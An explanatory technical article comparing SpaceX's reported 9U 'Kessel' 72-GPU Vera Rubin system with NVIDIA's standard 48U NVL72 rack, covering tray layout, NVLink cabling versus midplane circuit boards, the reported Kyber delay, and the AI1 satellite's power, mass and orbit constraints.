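# SpaceX's Kessel: Packaging a 72-GPU Vera Rubin System in 9U for Satellites, Compared with the Standard 48U Rack

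## The standard Vera Rubin NVL72 rack and what fills its 48U

Kessel is the reported code name of a computer that SpaceX is developing for data centers on the ground and, in part, for satellites. It contains the same 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet more than two meters tall. Reports from November 2026 put Kessel's height at about 40 cm, or 9 rack units, which is less than a fifth of the standard rack's 48. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, Kessel also keeps the NVL72's 36 central processors (CPUs) and nine switch trays but replaces the cables between them with a large circuit board. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA and SpaceX announced a similar machine for orbit, Kyber Galaxy, which is a modified NVL72 at one-third of the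 size and weight, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Making sense of either reduction requires knowing what the standard rack's 48 units hold.

A rack unit (U) is the standard step of height for equipment that bolts into a rack. It is 44.45 mm, or 1.75 inches, so 9U is 400 mm and 48U is 2,134 mm. The cabinet itself is a little taller. The server maker GIGABYTE has two product pages titled *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. The page for clusters of eight racks lists a rack height of 48U, and the page for a single rack lists an outer height of 2,300 mm, which leaves about 17 cm for the frame above and below the equipment. Rack units measure only height, so a 9U box could be as wide and deep as the original rack, or wider.

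### What takes up the height

The rack design is called Oberon. It first shipped in 2024 with NVIDIA's previous generation of chips, Blackwell, and NVIDIA has named a denser design, Kyber, as its successor. Most of the equipment comes in trays, flat modules that slide in from the front. According to NVIDIA, the rack has 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays.

Each compute tray carries four Rubin GPUs and two Vera CPUs on a pair of boards at the back, so the rack's 18 trays hold 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The front half of the tray is mostly for moving data in and out. It holds eight network cards, a separate processor for networking, storage and security tasks, solid-state drives, and the modules for power and management. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, a long study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, explain that NVIDIA removed the cables from this tray because workers easily damaged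 them during assembly and they had been the major point of failure in building the Blackwell version. The boards now plug into a small midplane across the middle of the tray. NVIDIA says assembly time has dropped from nearly two hours to five minutes.

A switch tray is simpler. It has four switch chips, so 36 in the rack, plus a small management computer.

GIGABYTE lists the compute tray as 1U high and each of the four power shelves as 3U, but gives no height for the switch trays or the two small management switches. The switch trays must be 1U each if their height is a whole number, because at 2U each the parts below would total at least 50U, more than the rack's 48U. The height used for the management switches is an assumption.

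| Part | Number | Height of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute trays | 18 | 1U | 18U |
| Switch trays | 9 | 1U (inferred) | 9U |
| Power shelves | 4 | 3U | 12U |
| Management switches | 2 | 1U (assumed) | 2U |
| Busbar, coolant manifolds, cable spine | at the rear | none | 0U |
| Remainder | | | 7U |
| Whole rack | | | 48U |

It is unclear what fills the last 7U. Some of it probably holds leak protection. Lenovo's *Rack front view*, a guide to a Blackwell rack, lists a drip pan for leaking coolant among the main parts, and NVIDIA lists leak containment trays among the components of its current racks. The rest may be free space. Blackwell racks, which have the same footprint, used eight 1U power shelves. The new shelves take up 4U more in total, so the Blackwell racks must have had some spare room.

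NVIDIA's documents therefore confirm the count of 27 trays. By GIGABYTE's dimensions, they take up 27U, or 56 percent of the rack's height. The other 21U, which includes the power shelves and empty slots, does no computing. Removing all of it would still leave a stack of trays 1.2 m high, three times the reported height of Kessel, so reaching 9U must also involve changing the trays or arranging them differently.

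The power shelves take up a quarter of the rack, more than anything except the compute trays. They convert three-phase alternating current from the building, at 415 to 480 volts, to direct current at about 50 volts. In Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a datasheet from one of the makers, the shelf is 131.4 mm thick, just under 3U, and delivers up to 110 kW from six power supplies. Four shelves can deliver 440 kW, about twice the rack's maximum draw, so the rack can keep running if one fails. The power supplies also contain capacitors to smooth the swings in load that AI work causes. According to NVIDIA, they store 400 joules per GPU, which comes to 28.8 kJ for the whole rack. That is enough for about 0.13 seconds at full power, too short to serve as backup power.

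NVIDIA describes the compute and switch trays as fanless, and they have no fans. The whole rack is usually described that way too, but Flex cools its power shelf with a fan, according to its datasheet.

Chu and colleagues expect some large customers to put the main power conversion in a separate cabinet, which could send 800 volts of direct current to the rack. Some shelves would still have to stay in the rack to step the voltage down, because the compute trays accept only 50 volts.

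The busbar, coolant manifolds and cable spine run vertically at the rear of the rack, so they take up depth instead of height. The busbar is a copper conductor that carries current from the power shelves to every tray. A rack that draws 220 kW at 50 volts needs 4,400 amperes. The busbar can carry 5,000, compared with 2,900 in the Blackwell rack, and needs its own liquid cooling.

### NVLink and the cable spine

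NVLink carries data between the GPUs. Operators spread a large AI model across many GPUs, which constantly need each other's results, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, different sub-networks ("experts") sit on different GPUs, and every token (a word or part of one) has to travel to the experts the model picks for it.

The current version, NVLink 6, gives each GPU 3.6 terabytes per second (TB/s), counting both directions. NVIDIA describes the switch trays as a single all-to-all network in which any GPU reaches any other with the same delay and bandwidth, so software can treat the rack as one large accelerator. The total for 72 GPUs is 259 TB/s, which NVIDIA rounds to 260. The ordinary network ports that lead out of the rack add up to 28.8 TB/s in NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet, a ninth as much. If the 72 GPUs were split among several boxes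 and joined over those ports, they would no longer be an NVL72 in any useful sense.

The GPUs have to share NVLink, which runs over copper in this rack, and that limits the distance. A fast electrical signal fades as it travels because the conductor's surface resists it and the surrounding insulation absorbs energy, and both losses grow with frequency. To double the bandwidth of NVLink 6 without doubling the wires, NVIDIA sends signals in both directions over the same pair of wires at the same time. The receiver at each end must then subtract its own outgoing signal from what it picks up. Chu and colleagues warn that a slight delay in that subtraction can bring the link down. They find it striking that NVIDIA makes the method work over a meter or more of copper, since other uses of it span less than 5 mm.

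The order of the trays keeps the runs short. In the Blackwell rack, Supermicro places nine switch trays between ten compute trays on one side and eight on the other. If Vera Rubin follows the same order, the longest vertical run is 18U, or 80 cm, from the outermost compute tray in the group of ten to the far end of the switch trays. Some long runs are unavoidable because every GPU connects to every switch chip.

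Optical fiber would remove the distance limit, and NVIDIA plans optical links between racks for a later 576-GPU system. Inside the rack, the drawback of fiber is the power its transceivers use. Chu and colleagues give 16 to 17 watts for a conventional 800-gigabit-per-second optical transceiver. Each GPU's NVLink traffic would need 18 transceivers at the GPU end and 18 at the switch end, for a total of roughly 43 kW across 72 GPUs, a fifth of the rack's maximum draw. Optics built into the chip package would cut this by perhaps 70 percent, based on the same study's estimate for other network links, but copper would still use much less power over 80 cm.

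All of that copper is in the cable spine, four cartridges at the back of the rack that hold 5,000 cables with a combined length of more than two miles. The cable count follows from the bandwidth. One pair of wires carries 400 gigabits per second, counting both directions. Each GPU's 3.6 terabytes per second is 28,800 gigabits per second, so each GPU needs 72 pairs and the rack needs 5,184. Two miles divided among 5,000 cables averages about 64 cm per cable, which is roughly consistent with the layout above.

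NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, which covers the Blackwell rack, describes trays with blind-mate connectors at the rear. These line up and engage by themselves as the tray slides in, so technicians don't have to plug in these cables one at a time. This suits a machine that people will service. NVIDIA allows technicians to swap a switch tray while the rest of the rack keeps running, but a compute tray has to go offline first.

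But Chu and colleagues report that packing some 5,000 cables into the Blackwell rack's spine caused reliability problems at scale, and that ordinary one-way signaling would have raised the number to 10,000 in the Vera Rubin rack. NVIDIA avoided that increase by changing the signaling, but kept the cables. The alternative is to replace the cables with a large midplane, as NVIDIA does in Kyber and SpaceX reportedly does in Kessel.

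### Cooling, size and mass

A cold plate is a metal plate with fine internal channels that sits against a chip, and coolant flowing through the channels carries the heat away. The manifolds, vertical pipes at the back of the rack, supply each tray with coolant and collect it once it is warm. Outside the rack, a coolant distribution unit pumps the coolant and transfers its heat to the building's water, which releases that heat into the outdoor air.

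NVIDIA designed the rack for coolant that arrives at 45°C, warm enough that sites in many climates can do without compressors. Chu and colleagues believe it may leave at up to 65°C. They note that one coolant distribution unit serves around ten Blackwell racks, and they expect operators to keep roughly that ratio with bigger units. Most of the pumps and heat exchangers are therefore elsewhere in the building and not counted in the 48U. A comparison with a satellite should account for this large cooling plant.

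GIGABYTE specifies a cabinet 600 mm wide and 1,200 mm deep. HPE lists a different product in the same type of rack at nearly the same size: 600 mm wide, 1,151 mm deep and 2,303 mm high. The volume is 1.66 cubic meters using GIGABYTE's figures.

NVIDIA says the rack weighs roughly 4,000 pounds (1,814 kg), which news articles round to 1,800 kg. HPE's product weighs 4,161 pounds (1,887 kg) with coolant, so NVIDIA's round number is believable. Averaged over the cabinet's volume, including the unused slots, the density is about 1,100 kg per cubic meter, slightly higher than water's. NVIDIA doesn't break down the total, so nobody outside the company can say how much of it is steel frame, power shelves and busbar, and how much is computer.

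### Power draw

Published figures for the rack's power range from 120 kW to 240 kW, and part of that range is a mistake. NVIDIA gives no power figure for the rack in its June 2026 datasheet. Chu and colleagues provide the most useful account, putting the rack's thermal design power, the level its power supply and cooling must sustain, at 180 to 220 kW.

The two ends of the range correspond to two operating modes, which software sets on identical hardware. In Max-Q, which NVIDIA regards as the best setting for performance per watt, each GPU may draw up to 1,800 watts. In Max-P, the setting for the highest absolute performance, the limit is 2,300 watts. Chu and colleagues explicitly tie the 220 kW to the 2,300-watt setting. They don't explicitly tie the 180 kW to Max-Q, but they say that Max-P raises the rack's draw by 20 percent, which would bring 180 kW to 216 kW. Max-P raises performance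 by well under 20 percent.

The GPUs' power draw supports this reading. At 1,800 watts each, the 72 GPUs draw 130 kW, which leaves 50 kW of the 180 kW total for CPUs, switches, network cards and everything else. At 2,300 watts each, they draw 166 kW, which leaves 54 kW of the 220 kW total. The remainder changes little between the two modes, as one would expect if the GPUs account for nearly all of the difference in total power.

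Equipment makers quote somewhat higher numbers. GIGABYTE states up to 240 kW per rack, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a cooling capacity of 227 kW per rack. These figures are meant for sizing a building's power supply and cooling, and they are consistent with a rack in Max-P plus a margin.

The 120 kW that King of Computer Media's *SpaceX and NVIDIA join forces to send an AI supercomputer into space* (2026) lists among its details of the Vera Rubin rack is a Blackwell figure. Chu and colleagues give 120 to 140 kW for Blackwell racks, and Supermicro gives 125 to 135 kW for its own. The figure is too low for Vera Rubin even in Max-Q, where the GPUs alone draw more than 120 kW.

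An owner could still run the newer rack at 120 kW, since NVIDIA lets users set any GPU power limit below 2,300 watts. Several large operators have run their GPUs below the maximum to save power. If the rack's other parts still drew 50 kW, each GPU would be limited to a little under 1,000 watts, just over half of what Max-Q allows.

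## Replacing the cable spine with a circuit board, 2025 to July 2026

The cable spine suits a tall stack of trays. All 27 trays in the standard rack face the same way, so their rear connectors line up in one vertical plane and the cable cartridges run up and down behind them. A much shorter machine has to put trays side by side or back to back. Its designers could still use cables, but the same 5,184 pairs of wires would have to bend, cross and reach their connectors in the gap left between the trays.

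A midplane uses that gap. It is a rigid circuit board with connectors on both faces, and thin copper lines inside it, called traces, replace the cables. Compute modules plug into one face and switch modules into the other. SpaceX reportedly chose an 84-layer midplane for Kessel. NVIDIA had already shown the idea on a larger scale in Kyber.

### Kyber's layout

NVIDIA showed a Kyber prototype at its GTC conference in March 2025. ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA Rubin NVL576 Kyber Midplane is Huge* describes a chassis with 18 compute blades at the front, NVLink switches at the rear and a midplane between them. The midplane has 18 columns of four connectors, presumably one per blade.

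Blade servers have used midplanes for many years. In an air-cooled server, the board blocks the airflow, so designers cut openings in it and lose space for connectors and traces. Kyber's liquid cooling let NVIDIA leave the board solid. ServeTheHome notes that NVIDIA also moved the fans and power supplies out of the prototype rack to fit in more computing, so part of Kyber's density comes from housing that equipment elsewhere.

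By March 2026 NVIDIA had rearranged the design into two chassis of 18 compute blades each, with four GPUs and two CPUs on each blade, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) in *Nvidia*, SemiAnalysis's review of that year's GTC. The prototype had four chassis, with two GPUs on each blade, so the total is still 144 GPUs. Twelve switch blades, with six switch chips each, sit behind the compute blades. Each chassis has one midplane, and every switch blade plugs into both midplanes.

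Each GPU has 72 pairs of wires for NVLink, one to each of the rack's 72 switch chips. The whole rack needs 10,368 pairs. Half of them, 5,184, pass through each midplane, the same number as in the cable spine of a standard NVL72. One Kyber midplane is therefore a good guide to what a board for a 72-GPU machine has to carry.

*Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) says a cabled version of Kyber would need more than 20,000 cables, about twice the number calculated here. The higher figure would be right for ordinary one-way signaling, which needs twice as many pairs.

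Kyber still uses some cables, although Heise's *Kyber Rack* calls it a platform without them. Patel and colleagues report that short copper cables inside each switch blade connect the switch chips to the connectors at the midplane, because the distance is too long for traces. NVIDIA set the switch chips further back to make room for these cables, so a midplane that saves height can still add some depth.

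### Why Kyber has both 144 and 576 GPUs

The two numbers differ because NVIDIA changed what it counts as a GPU. A GPU package can contain several dies, the separate pieces of silicon that do the computing. In 2025 NVIDIA counted dies. Kyber was to have 144 Rubin Ultra GPU packages with four dies each, so NVIDIA described it as connecting 576 GPUs. The company later switched to counting packages and renamed the standard Vera Rubin rack from NVL144 to NVL72.

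NVIDIA then reused both of the old numbers for different machines:

| Name | Year | Hardware | What the number counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | 2025 | One Oberon rack, 72 packages | Dies |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | The same rack | Packages |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2025 | One Kyber rack, 144 packages | Dies |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 2026 | One Kyber rack, 144 packages | Packages |
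| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2026 | Eight Oberon racks, 576 packages | Packages |

The 2026 version of the NVL576 uses Oberon racks instead of Kyber racks. Patel and colleagues expect it to use copper within each rack and optical links between racks, and to ship only in small numbers for testing.

The count of dies is also out of date. In March 2026 NVIDIA was still showing a Rubin Ultra with four computing dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*. Tom's Hardware reports that around the end of June NVIDIA replaced the four-die version with a two-die one, halving the computing power of each package. A Kyber rack with 144 of the newer packages would contain 288 dies.

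### How a board carries thousands of fast signals

A signal travelling from a GPU to a switch crosses the compute blade's board, a connector, the midplane, a second connector and the cable in the switch blade, weakening at every step. The receiver can recover the signal only if the total loss stays within a budget, and the midplane can account for only part of that loss.

Traces usually lose more signal per centimeter than good cables. At frequencies around 50 GHz, current flows only in about the outer 0.3 micrometers of the copper. A flat, narrow trace has less surface to carry the current than a thicker wire, so its resistance is higher. Board makers also roughen copper foil so that it sticks to the insulation, and roughness on this scale raises the resistance further.

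The insulation also absorbs part of the signal. The loss in decibels is roughly 91 × *f* × √*Dk* × *Df* × *L*, where *f* is the frequency in gigahertz and *L* is the length in meters. *Dk*, the dielectric constant, determines how fast the signal travels, and *Df*, the dissipation factor, measures how much energy the material absorbs. In a 50 cm trace at 50 GHz, with a *Dk* of 3.2 and a *Df* of 0.002, the insulation absorbs about 8 dB, and 15 percent of the signal's power gets through. Halving *Df* halves the loss to 4 dB, and 39 percent gets through. The choice of material therefore matters a lot on a large board, though these values are illustrative and not the specifications of any product.

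That material is laminate, sheets of glass cloth and resin with copper foil on the surface. The industry labels low-loss laminates with an M and a number, and a higher number generally means less loss. According to TrendForce's *Rubin’s Cableless Architecture and ASIC High-Layer HDI Designs* (2025), NVIDIA's Rubin servers use M8U for the switch trays and M9 for the midplane. Both grades have the same very smooth foil, but TrendForce says M8U uses low-loss glass cloth and M9 uses quartz glass cloth. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* (龙, July 2026), a Chinese report, also lists PTFE (Teflon), another low-loss material, for Kyber's midplane. M10 is the next grade up from M9.

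Even with better laminate, the traces are hard to fit on the board. Traces on the same layer can't cross without touching, and each GPU's 72 pairs have to fan out to 12 switch blades, six pairs to each. Designers normally put a solid sheet of copper between signal layers to shield them from each other, so about half the layers carry no data. If 38 of a board's 78 layers carry signals, each must hold around 136 pairs. These pairs also have to pass between thousands of vias, the plated holes that connect the pins on the surface to the layers inside.

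If a via's hole continues past the layer where the signal leaves it, the extra length reflects part of the signal. At 50 GHz, about 0.8 mm of extra length can nearly cancel the signal. Manufacturers drill out the excess from the other side of the board, which requires drilling to an exact depth thousands of times without cutting into the layer that carries the signal.

A board with fewer layers may need a lower-loss laminate, because each layer has to hold more traces. Those traces must then be narrower or take longer routes, and both add loss.

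### Layers, area and yield

Yield is the share of finished boards that work. If each layer independently has a 99 percent chance of being free of serious defects, 46 percent of 78-layer boards would work, but only 21 percent of 156-layer boards. The 99 percent is an assumption, as the companies don't publish their yields. Doubling the area of every layer would have the same effect as doubling the number of layers, since it also doubles the number of places where a defect can occur.

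Real manufacturing is more forgiving than this, because manufacturers can inspect layers before pressing them together. Trade analyses that Tom's Hardware cites describe the Kyber midplane as three 26-layer sections laminated into one 78-layer board. The manufacturer can test each section before the final pressing and throw away only the bad ones. But a mistake in the final pressing, drilling or plating can ruin all 78 layers.

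Alignment gets harder as the board grows because laminate shrinks and stretches slightly under heat and pressure. A change of 0.01 percent across a meter moves a feature by 100 micrometers, four times the 25-micrometer trace spacing in the same analyses. The materials that reduce loss add to the difficulty, since quartz wears out drill bits and PTFE is soft and hard to bond.

The 25-micrometer figure is doubtful. 龙 applies it to the width of the traces as well as the gaps, but a trace that narrow would lose a great deal of signal over a long run. If the figure is right, it may apply only to the most crowded parts of the board.

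Manufacturers also have to keep the impedance of each trace, the ratio of voltage to current as a signal travels along it, within 5 percent of its target. Where impedance changes, part of the signal reflects back. A 5 percent change reflects only about 2.4 percent of the voltage, but Kyber's links carry signals both ways over the same pair, so the reflection arrives together with an incoming signal that may have faded to a few percent of its original voltage.

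### 78 layers or 156

The July reports put Kyber's midplane at 78 layers. In November, 凤凰网's *曝SpaceX探索服务器机架层“去英伟达化* (2026), a Chinese account of SemiAnalysis's posts about Kessel, put the earlier Kyber plan at 156 layers. Both versions use M9 laminate.

The 156 figure may be the total for two 78-layer boards, since a Kyber rack has two midplanes. But SemiAnalysis compared it with the 84 layers of Kessel's single board and concluded that Kessel's lower count would make manufacturing easier. That comparison makes sense only if 156 is the count for one board, because a 78-layer Kyber board would have fewer layers than Kessel's.

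A change of design is more likely. Seventy-eight layers would make three sections of 26, and 156 would make six. In November 2025, TrendForce reported up to 104 layers for boards in Rubin servers, including the midplane, which would make four. NVIDIA may have tried several stacks built from similar sections. This is a guess based on arithmetic, and TrendForce was describing Rubin servers in general, so its 104-layer board may not be Kyber's.

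One of the numbers may also be wrong. The 78 comes from unnamed trade analyses and the 156 from the account of SemiAnalysis's posts. 钛媒体's *交期最长20周，高端PCB正在卡住AI扩产* still gave 78 layers on November 26, but it was describing reports from the middle of the year, so it adds little evidence. NVIDIA hasn't published a layer count that would show which is right.

The trade analyses also put the board's area close to a square meter, which seems too large. If Kyber is as wide as the standard rack, 60 cm, a board of that area would be nearly 1.7 m tall, and two wouldn't fit one above the other. The figure may cover both midplanes or describe an older design.

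### The reported delay

On July 5, 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote on X that Kyber had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028. It blamed the midplane, which it said "remains challenging" to manufacture (quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*). According to 龙, SemiAnalysis also said that the NVL576 would probably be delayed or stay at low volume because of problems with its optical links. Tom's Hardware conflates the two problems, saying that the midplane connects eight Oberon racks, when the optical links do that.

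NVIDIA had been working on a stopgap called NVL72x2, which connected two back-to-back Oberon racks with copper links. SemiAnalysis said the company canceled it after large customers objected to its unusual design and the work of running it. The cancellation would leave NVIDIA without a proven way to connect more than 72 Rubin Ultra packages over NVLink in 2027. The reported delay did not include the standard Vera Rubin NVL72.

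NVIDIA answered on July 6, "Our roadmap is intact." It gave no details in response to follow-up questions, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that the roadmap could be the original or a revised one. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) treated the statement as a denial. In mid-July, Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin machines but didn't address the rumored Kyber delay, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026). *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reported that suppliers in Taiwan said any delay was unlikely to change NVIDIA's chip plans or its position in the market.

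Later news hasn't resolved this. In November, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reported that NVIDIA still planned Vera Rubin Ultra for 2027 and its successor, Feynman, for 2028. NVIDIA could meet those dates even if Kyber were late, because it also plans to sell Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks. On December 1, *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (Voltgrid News, 2026) still gave the second half of 2027 for the 144-GPU Kyber rack, citing NVIDIA's roadmap. SemiAnalysis's claim is specific and the manufacturing problem is credible, but NVIDIA has neither confirmed a delay nor publicly shown that it can make the midplane in volume.

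## The satellite's power and mass limits, June to August 2026

While NVIDIA was working on Kyber's midplane, SpaceX was designing AI1, a satellite built around a single large AI computer. AI1 is the first generation of Starmind, a planned constellation that would run AI models in orbit and send the results to Earth through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. A shorter rack mainly saves floor space in a data center, but mass and power matter more in orbit. SpaceX has published much more about AI1's power than about its mass.

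### The June design and its revisions

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, presented the AI1 satellite in a video in June 2026. SpaceX's *STARMIND* page lists an average of 120 kW and a peak of 150 kW for the computing payload, and 70 kW per ton for the vehicle. With its solar wings open, the satellite is 70 m across and 20 m tall. *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*, from Tom's Hardware, gives an altitude of about 600 km. Musk compared the payload to one GB300 rack, a Blackwell machine that draws around 140 kW.

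Chu and colleagues estimate that a Vera Rubin rack needs 180 to 220 kW, more than the June satellite could supply, so the satellite could have run one only with its GPUs well below full power. On July 16 Musk raised the peak to about 250 kW, with help from batteries, and the average to about 160 kW. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), a post on a Tesla accessory seller's blog, cites Musk's explanation that GPUs running AI models around the clock average roughly two-thirds of their peak power. Two-thirds of 250 kW is 167 kW, close to the average Musk gave.

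SpaceX's page describes AI1 as open to chips from any vendor, but on August 4 the company posted that the satellites would carry Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs (Leong, 2026, *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers*). On SpaceX's second-quarter earnings call, Musk described the computer as a Vera Rubin NVL72 optimized for orbit. SpaceX also plans to use the same form factor on the ground, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*. This plan is consistent with the later reports about Kessel.

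On August 24, NVIDIA (2026) confirmed that the first Starmind satellite would use an optimized NVL72, but gave no power figure. Buntz (2026) reports a revised rating of 175 kW on average and 250 kW at peak in *SpaceX unveils $100B Louisiana spaceport, targets 175 kW NVIDIA AI system*, but doesn't say where the numbers came from. SpaceX's own page still showed the June figures on August 19, so the 175 kW is a reported figure rather than a published SpaceX specification.

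The solar array's reported power also rose, from 150 kW in June (Quartz, 2026) to 210 kW in August (King of Computer Media). In October, Musk said each AI1 would have more than 250 kW of solar panels, according to Jin (2026) in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*.

| 2026 | Average for computing | Peak for computing | Solar array | Wingspan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
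| June | 120 kW | 150 kW | 150 kW | 70 m |
| July | about 160 kW | about 250 kW | no new figure | no new figure |
| August | 175 kW | 250 kW | 210 kW | about 75 m |
| October | no new figure | no new figure | over 250 kW | over 75 m |

Musk is targeting the fourth quarter of 2027 for the first launch, "with significant scale in 2028." Techzine's *SpaceXAI sends Nvidia’s Vera Rubin into space* notes that NVIDIA's announcement doesn't include these dates. In July, Basenor had reported prototype launches in early 2027 and volume production late that year. A prototype could still fly early without the full computer.

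SpaceX was more cautious in its Form S-1, which it filed with US regulators in May before selling shares. Buntz quotes the filing as projecting orbital deployment "as early as 2028" and describing the program as relying on "unproven technologies, or technologies that do not exist." A company can face lawsuits over misleading statements in such a filing, so it has good reason to list every risk. Even so, Musk's date allows for no delay beyond the filing's earliest projection.

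Musk also wrote in August that the design is "significantly simpler, lower cost, denser and lighter than a traditional rack," but he gave no dimensions, mass or price. "Lighter" is plausible, because a satellite doesn't need a data center cabinet or equipment that converts alternating current. "Simpler" is more debatable. A midplane removes thousands of cables, but the problems with Kyber's midplane suggest that it can shift the difficulty from assembly to circuit board manufacturing. The cost claim is the hardest to assess. The processors and their memory probably account for most of the rack's price, and the orbital version has the same number of them.

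### The mass budget

SpaceX's page gives no mass for AI1, but its ratio of 70 kW per ton implies about 1.7 tons at the June average of 120 kW, or about 2.1 tons at the peak of 150 kW. The ratio presumably covers the whole satellite, since the page labels it "vehicle efficiency." These estimates are uncertain because SpaceX may have rounded the ratio or meant it as a goal.

The standard rack weighs about 1.8 tons. That is more than the entire lighter satellite and 85 percent of the heavier one, which would have about 330 kg left for everything else. Musk, quoted in the Miami Herald, has described an AI satellite as "essentially a lot of solar cells, a radiator" and some laser links. The solar cells alone would probably weigh more than 330 kg. The June array would cover about 600 square meters, so it would weigh 600 kg even at an optimistic 1 kg per square meter.

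Neither SpaceX's page nor the reports of the new power figures restated the satellite's power-to-mass ratio, so it is unclear how far the August revision eased the problem. SpaceX also doesn't say whether the ratio uses average or peak power. If it is still 70 kW per ton, the satellite would have a mass of 2.5 tons based on the average of 175 kW, or 3.6 tons based on the peak of 250 kW. An unmodified rack would take up 73 percent of the mass in the first case and 51 percent in the second. The ratio may also have changed, since the new design needs larger arrays and radiators as well as a more powerful computer.

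SpaceX may mean the US short ton of 907 kg rather than the metric ton. Every estimate above would then fall by 9 percent, and the standard rack would account for 93 percent of the heavier June satellite's mass.

The number of satellites per launch provides a rough check on the satellite's mass. Basenor gives 30 to 50 per flight of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. If Starship carries 100 metric tons, each satellite could weigh up to 2.0 to 3.3 tons, close to the range calculated from the ratio. This is weak evidence, because the folded satellites might fill the cargo bay before they reach the rocket's weight limit.

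King of Computer Media notes that the much smaller Falcon 9 can lift 22.8 tons to low orbit, and suggests that it could carry several racks. It could carry the racks alone, but each one also needs solar arrays and radiators in orbit, so the number it can launch depends on how much of each satellite's mass the computer takes up.

The standard rack runs at 175 kW, or 96 kW per ton of its own mass. The whole satellite is supposed to reach 70 kW per ton, which at 175 kW means a total mass of 2.5 tons. The rack would leave just over a quarter of that for everything that powers, cools and steers the satellite. Kyber Galaxy weighs roughly half a metric ton, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit*, and would leave about 2 tons for those parts.

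### Solar arrays and the 250 kW peak

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter to a panel facing the Sun directly. The array's output is that figure multiplied by the array's area, the efficiency of its cells and the fraction left after other losses, such as gaps between cells.

Quartz reports 250 watts per square meter for the June array, or 18 percent of the incoming sunlight. Cells that are 22 percent efficient would produce about that much with other losses of 15 percent, and silicon cells can reach that efficiency. The more expensive multi-junction cells found on many spacecraft can reach 30 percent, which would give about 350 watts per square meter with the same losses.

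| Array output | Area with 22 percent cells | Area with 30 percent cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 kW | 600 m² | 430 m² |
| 210 kW | 840 m² | 605 m² |
| 250 kW | 1,000 m² | 720 m² |

The most recent figure, more than 250 kW, came from Musk in October, so it is the best guide to the current design. The 150 kW array was out of date by July, when Musk raised the average load to 160 kW. The 210 kW array could run a 175 kW computer in full sunlight, but with little power to spare.

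The wingspan has grown by only about 7 percent since June, while the output has grown by at least 67 percent, so a 250 kW array would need a different shape or better cells. If the wings were still the same height, each square meter would have to produce nearly 390 watts, which is 29 percent of the incoming sunlight. Taller wings seem more likely. SpaceX's June dimensions leave room for them, since 600 square meters of panels over a 70-meter span would average less than 9 meters in height, and the satellite is 20 meters tall.

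SpaceX has changed the wings' proportions before. A version Musk showed in March had arrays almost 170 m long for a 100 kW power system, according to PVTIME's *SpaceX Unveils 170-Metre Space Solar Arrays* (2026).

Batteries would have to help with the 250 kW peak, as Musk said in July. With a 210 kW array, they would supply at least 40 kW of it, plus whatever the satellite's pumps, lasers and thrusters draw. A 250 kW array comes closer to covering the peak alone, but if 6 percent of the power turns into heat on its way to the computer, only 235 kW arrives. Panels also lose output as radiation damages their cells. At an assumed loss of 2 percent a year, a 250 kW array would produce about 226 kW after five years.

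The size of the battery depends on how long the peaks last. Supplying an extra 40 kW for ten minutes takes less than 7 kWh, but four hours would take 160 kWh. Musk's average covers 24 hours, so the peaks could last for hours while many customers are awake. SpaceX could also limit the GPUs' power or send some of the work to other satellites. It hasn't published the length of the peaks or the size of the battery.

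### Eclipses and the choice of orbit

At an altitude of 600 km, a satellite circles the Earth in about 97 minutes. In the worst case, when the Sun lies in the plane of the orbit, the satellite spends about 35 of those minutes in the Earth's shadow. Running a 175 kW computer for 35 minutes takes about 100 kWh.

The battery would have to be much larger than that, because lithium-ion cells wear out sooner when each cycle drains more of their charge, and the satellite would pass through the shadow about 15 times a day, or 5,400 times a year. If each eclipse used 40 percent of the capacity, the battery would need to hold about 255 kWh. At an assumed 200 watt-hours per kilogram for the complete battery, it would weigh 1.3 tons, more than half the mass of a 2.5-ton satellite.

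The solar array would also have to be larger, because it must recharge the battery while powering the computer. If 10 percent of the energy is lost in charging and discharging, a constant 175 kW load would require about 290 kW from the panels during each hour of sunlight.

SpaceX plans to avoid most of this by using a sun-synchronous orbit. The Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane of a satellite's orbit. At 600 km and an inclination of about 98 degrees, the plane turns about one degree a day, which matches the Earth's movement around the Sun. The orbit therefore keeps nearly the same angle to the Sun all year.

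The amount of sunlight a satellite gets in sun-synchronous orbit depends on the angle between its orbit and the Sun. If it crosses the equator at noon and midnight, local time, it goes through a long eclipse on every orbit. In a dawn-dusk orbit, it follows the line between day and night and stays in sunlight most of the time. On its page, SpaceX promises "continuous solar power" in sun-synchronous orbit, which makes sense only for an orbit at or near dawn-dusk.

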